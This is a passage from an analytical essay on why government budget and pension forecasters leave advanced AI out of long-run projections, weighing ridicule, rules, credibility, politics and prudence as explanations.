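Officials plausibly feel the same embarrassment. Actuaries and budget economists depend on the respect of their peers, as academics do, and also on the confidence of legislators. But unlike academics, officials mostly cannot choose unusual research topics, so this explanation needs evidence from government itself.

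### Laughter at the White House

The best-known episode took place at a White House press briefing on 30 March 2023. A few days earlier, the Future of Life Institute had published an open letter asking AI companies to pause their largest experiments. Peter Doocy of Fox News asked the press secretary, Karine Jean-Pierre, whether the government would regulate AI as the signatories wanted.

The White House transcript records no laughter at that question. Jean-Pierre pointed to the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a set of principles from the previous October, and described a "comprehensive process" for dealing with AI's risks and opportunities.

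Doocy then quoted an expert from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who had written that without an indefinite pause "literally everyone on Earth will die". He asked, "Would you agree that does not sound good?" People in the room laughed, as did Jean-Pierre, who told him his delivery was "quite something". "It sounds crazy. But is it?" he replied. She again cited the comprehensive process. When he asked whether President Biden worried that AI might become self-aware, she said the administration was taking the matter "very seriously", and ended by thanking him for the drama.

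Asher's (2023) article for The Independent, *Karine Jean-Pierre laughs as Peter Doocy asks*, focused mainly on Jean-Pierre's laughter. The transcript makes the exchange look less dismissive. Doocy had phrased the question as a joke, and the room was already in a light mood because the previous question was about whether Biden would attend a baseball game.

The episode is weak evidence that ridicule keeps AI out of projections. A reporter raised the subject, and no official lost anything. The warning was about human extinction rather than the growth, jobs or tax revenue that governments project. At most, a civil servant watching the briefing might have decided not to bring up superintelligence in a meeting yet.

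The laughter also revealed little about policy. Fox News' *White House responds to concerns about AI development* reported that the administration was staying "largely on the sidelines" and that Jean-Pierre would not say whether it wanted Congress to regulate AI. A press secretary with no new policy to announce would probably have given much the same answer if nobody had laughed.

### The scientists' statement of May 2023

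The tone soon changed in both Washington and London. On 4 May, five weeks after the briefing, Vice President Kamala Harris met the heads of Google, Microsoft and two other AI companies as the administration announced measures on AI's risks (PBS, *White House holds news briefing as administration turns attention to AI risks*, 2023).

On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a research group, published a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most respected scientists in the field, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Two days later Biden mentioned an Oval Office meeting about whether AI could "overtake human thinking and planning". Britain's prime minister, Rishi Sunak, also spoke of the threat of "superintelligent"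 AI after meeting the heads of AI companies.

By September, such ideas were gaining prominence in high-level policy discussions, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2023), a think tank. But it still called superintelligence "sci-fi-esque", so some embarrassment remained.

The statement probably made the subject safer to discuss, because an official could now cite eminent scientists instead of a philosopher or a science fiction writer. But its influence is easy to overstate. Harris's meeting took place nearly four weeks earlier, and the popularity of ChatGPT had already made AI hard for politicians to ignore. The heads of the companies were also meeting ministers directly, and a minister may listen to them because they invest in large data centres.

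Ridicule was probably not the main obstacle to including advanced AI in projections. If it had been, the projections would probably have changed within a few years of the statement. Agencies did start writing about AI, but neither CBO nor the OBR has produced a projection in which machines do most work.

### Anecdotes where a survey is needed

No one seems to have published a survey asking pension actuaries or budget forecasters whether fear of embarrassment affects what they write about AI. The direct evidence is anecdotal, like the White House briefing, and most of the anecdotes involve academics, politicians or journalists.

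The survey by Karger and colleagues offers an indirect test of whether fear of ridicule keeps forecasts low. Economists forecasting growth in its rapid scenario had little reason to fear ridicule, because the researchers had supplied the dramatic assumption. Their median forecast was still only 3.5 per cent a year, which suggests that many economists sincerely expect modest effects. But even their overall forecast was well above CBO's, so something besides economists' views may be keeping official projections low.

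Former officials seem somewhat freer to consider large effects from AI. Douglas Elmendorf, the former CBO director, has co-written calculations that use a boost to growth ten times as large as the one CBO allows for AI. But he is also no longer bound by CBO's rules and deadlines, so his example does not show that embarrassment holds back serving staff.

The reception of Wynne and Derr's singularity chart for the Dallas Fed is the closest thing to an official forecaster being mocked. It shows that a forecaster who includes extreme outcomes can expect some teasing, but also that a central bank's economists could publish such a chart anyway.

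The reputational risk of bringing up AI must have fallen further since then. A British official who warned in 2023 that AI might improve itself could have seemed eccentric, but one who says so now, in December 2026, is repeating what the prime minister told a committee of MPs a few days ago.

### What the other explanations predict

The rival explanations have different implications for baselines and for alternative scenarios, so the projections themselves provide some evidence.

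| Explanation | Expected in the baseline | Expected in alternative scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Officials fear ridicule | Larger AI effects once respected people discuss them | The same |
| Rules require a projection of unchanged policy | Little or no AI | Large AI effects, since the rules do not forbid them |
| Agencies protect their credibility | Figures close to those of other agencies | Growth rates that other experts already accept |
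| Politicians think about the next election | High growth where ministers control the forecast | Few scenarios with job losses |
| There is no obvious action to take | No AI where officials have no response ready | The same |
| Prudence | Low growth | Scenarios in which AI harms the public finances |

### Rules and instructions

Official forecasters must assume unchanged policy, which restricts what they assume about laws but not about technology. Their need to produce a single middle estimate matters more, and is a good explanation for why they make only a small allowance for AI in a ten-year baseline.

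Rules do not explain why human-level AI is missing from the alternative scenarios, where forecasters have much more freedom. Even the most optimistic American, British and Australian scenarios stay within growth rates that those countries have already had.

The rules also differ widely. The American trustees publish a best estimate, the European Commission needs assumptions that make 27 countries comparable, and Japan's ministry says its pension review should cover a wide range of plausible futures. None of their projections includes human-level AI. Since all three leave it out under such different rules, the rules are probably not the main reason.

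Ordering agencies to include AI might work better than removing an obstacle to including it. Congress ordered the Pentagon to plan for AGI and used the term in the law, so an officer who raises the subject in a meeting is now following orders and doesn't need courage to do it. Nobody has given a similar order to CBO, the OBR or the Social Security actuaries. CBO did report on AI at the House Budget Committee's request, but it didn't estimate the size of any effect, so a useful order would have to require numerical estimates.

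### Credibility and the safety of the consensus

A budget agency is useful only if opposing politicians accept its figures. CBO's baseline helps decide whether a bill breaks the budget rules, and it could not do that if half of Congress thought its growth forecast absurd. The agency would therefore have reason to be cautious even if none of its forecasters feared ridicule, because the loss of trust would harm the agency itself.

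Agencies protect their credibility partly by checking their figures against others', as the Australian Treasury and the American actuaries do. Official estimates of AI's effect are correspondingly close together. CBO's allowance is about 0.08 percentage points of TFP growth a year for the whole economy. The OBR's 0.2 points of labour productivity growth equals about 0.13 points of TFP growth.

Both are close to Acemoglu's 0.07, the lowest of the prominent estimates. A forecaster who took the midpoint between Acemoglu's estimate and Aghion and Bunel's would use nearly 0.4, three to five times the official figures. The OBR could have cited the OECD to support a higher number. Agreement with other experts therefore explains why the official figures are similar, but not why they are all near the bottom of the range.

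Past criticism may explain the rest of the caution. The OBR has had to cut its productivity forecasts several times, and critics of the American trustees usually call their growth figures too high. Forecasters who have learned that optimism draws criticism tend to choose the low end of a range, even if they don't consider AI a silly subject.

This caution could fade quickly if one respected agency published a much larger scenario and survived the criticism.

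Governments are now also criticized for growth projections that are too low. Bill Browne, for example, argues that the Australian Treasury's growth figure is too low given what the Treasury writes about AI. Such criticism is still unusual, but it makes a low figure slightly less comfortable to publish.

### Short political horizons

Elected politicians have less reason than actuaries to think about 2060. If human-level AI has a 2 per cent chance of arriving in any year, the chance that it arrives during a four-year presidential term is about 8 per cent. Over a 75-year projection it is 78 per cent. Even if a president and an actuary agreed on every fact, only the president could reasonably put the subject aside.

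Elections give politicians a reason to ignore distant problems, but not distant good news that they can use today. Growth forecasts are higher where politicians control them, as the gap between White House and CBO forecasts shows. An incumbent facing voters would be happy to publish a forecast in which AI greatly increases growth, but much less happy to publish one in which it causes mass unemployment.

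Short political horizons help explain why politicians have not asked independent forecasting agencies for other projections. A minister who ordered a study of how AI might shrink the tax base by 2050 would get bad headlines now, and the benefit would go to a successor several elections later. Elections do not explain why the agencies themselves use low numbers, because governments made the agencies independent largely to protect their forecasts from electoral optimism.

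### The lack of an obvious response

Officials may also avoid a subject because they would not know what to do about it. In his 2006 talk, Bostrom said "we don't really know" how people should reduce the gravest risks, and warned that ideas that look good can make matters worse. He mainly recommended more research and new institutions.

This fits the uneven way governments treat AI. They have acted where they could see something to do, such as testing advanced models or studying how commanders could override an AI system. The right response on pensions is much less clear, because a growth boom and a wage collapse call for different policies, and a minister may see little point in a scenario that doesn't lead to a recommendation.

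One answer is that governments can wait and adapt. In a paper on nanotechnology, Michael Crow and Daniel Sarewitz argued that preparing for the future takes knowledge, an ability to learn from experience, attention to the present, and institutions that can respond to change, but not accurate prediction. Bostrom objected that each of these depends on prediction too. Experience is useful only if its lessons will still apply, and judging which institutions will prove resilient requires some idea of what they will face.

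For public finances, both sides are partly right. Parliament can change a tax rate within months, so it can safely leave many decisions about taxing AI until the evidence is better. Pension changes need more notice, because people decide how much to save and when to retire based on promises made decades earlier. Someone who learns at 64 that the state can no longer afford the promised pension has little time to adjust. Governments can reasonably wait on policies they can change quickly, and a projection could help identify the ones they can't.

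Bostrom also thinks some distant events are easier to predict than near ones. We may not know where a traveller will be one hour after she sets out, but we may be confident that she will have arrived after five hours. The same could be true of AI. A budget office may be unable to say whether AI will do most office work in 2031, but still have good reason to plan for the possibility that it will by 2070.

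### Is it prudent to leave AI out?

The best argument for a low baseline is that politicians would misuse a high one. Tax rises and pension cuts are unpopular, and a forecast that AI will make them unnecessary would give Congress an excuse to postpone them. Social Security's reserves run out in 2034. If Congress waited until then for an AI boom that did not come, it would have to find the missing money almost at once. This worry has a precedent in the surpluses the United States projected in 2001, which mostly failed to materialize.

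Underestimating AI is also usually easier for a government to correct than overestimating it. If a government raises taxes to close a deficit and AI then makes the country rich, it can cut taxes again, but if it borrows in expectation of growth that never arrives, later taxpayers have to cover the shortfall. The argument is weaker for raising the pension age, since a government cannot give people back the extra years they spent working.

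However, the argument assumes that AI can only help the public finances. AI could also shrink the tax base by moving income from wages to profits, as in the OBR's illustration, or putting people out of work. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that AI reduces the deficit by 4 per cent of GDP, and a 10 per cent chance that it increases it by the same amount. On average, AI would then reduce the deficit by 0.4 per cent of GDP. A prudent finance minister would not spend that money, but would want a plan for the 10 per cent chance. That is a reason to keep the good outcome out of the baseline but publish the bad one beside it.

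Prudence also does not explain all the agencies' behaviour. The American trustees assume that labour's share of GDP will recover and that women will have more children than they do now. Both assumptions make the pension deficit look smaller, so actuaries who were shading their figures to discourage delay would be unlikely to choose them. The evidence suggests that the trustees' figures are, as they say, their best estimates.

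The OBR comes closer to a prudent approach. It keeps AI's contribution to growth small and publishes its labour-share illustration separately, though the illustration covers only lost revenue, not the cost of supporting people without work.

### Open discussion, similar numbers

Agencies now write freely about AI, but Australia and the United States have not changed their long-run productivity assumptions, and the OBR has not changed its estimate of AI's effect.

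This pattern is strong evidence against the simplest ridicule explanation, that officials are too embarrassed to mention AI at all, though that may well have been true before 2023. The pattern is still consistent with a narrower version, in which forecasters can write that AI will be transformative without risking ridicule but cannot project 10 per cent growth. This version is hard to test, because forecasters would publish the same numbers if they sincerely expected slow adoption or wanted to stay close to other agencies' projections.

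Sincere doubt and pressure to follow the consensus probably explain more of the omission. The economists in Karger and colleagues' survey expected modest growth even when told to assume extraordinarily capable machines. Agencies that rely on such economists would need a strong reason to publish a bolder projection, and they don't have one unless ministers or legislators instruct them to.

The Take-Off scenario from Britain's Government Office for Science shows that advanced AI is no longer a taboo subject, but officials there only had to describe the scenario. A budget forecaster would have to put numbers on it and defend each one to people who could point to decades of data in which nothing similar had happened.
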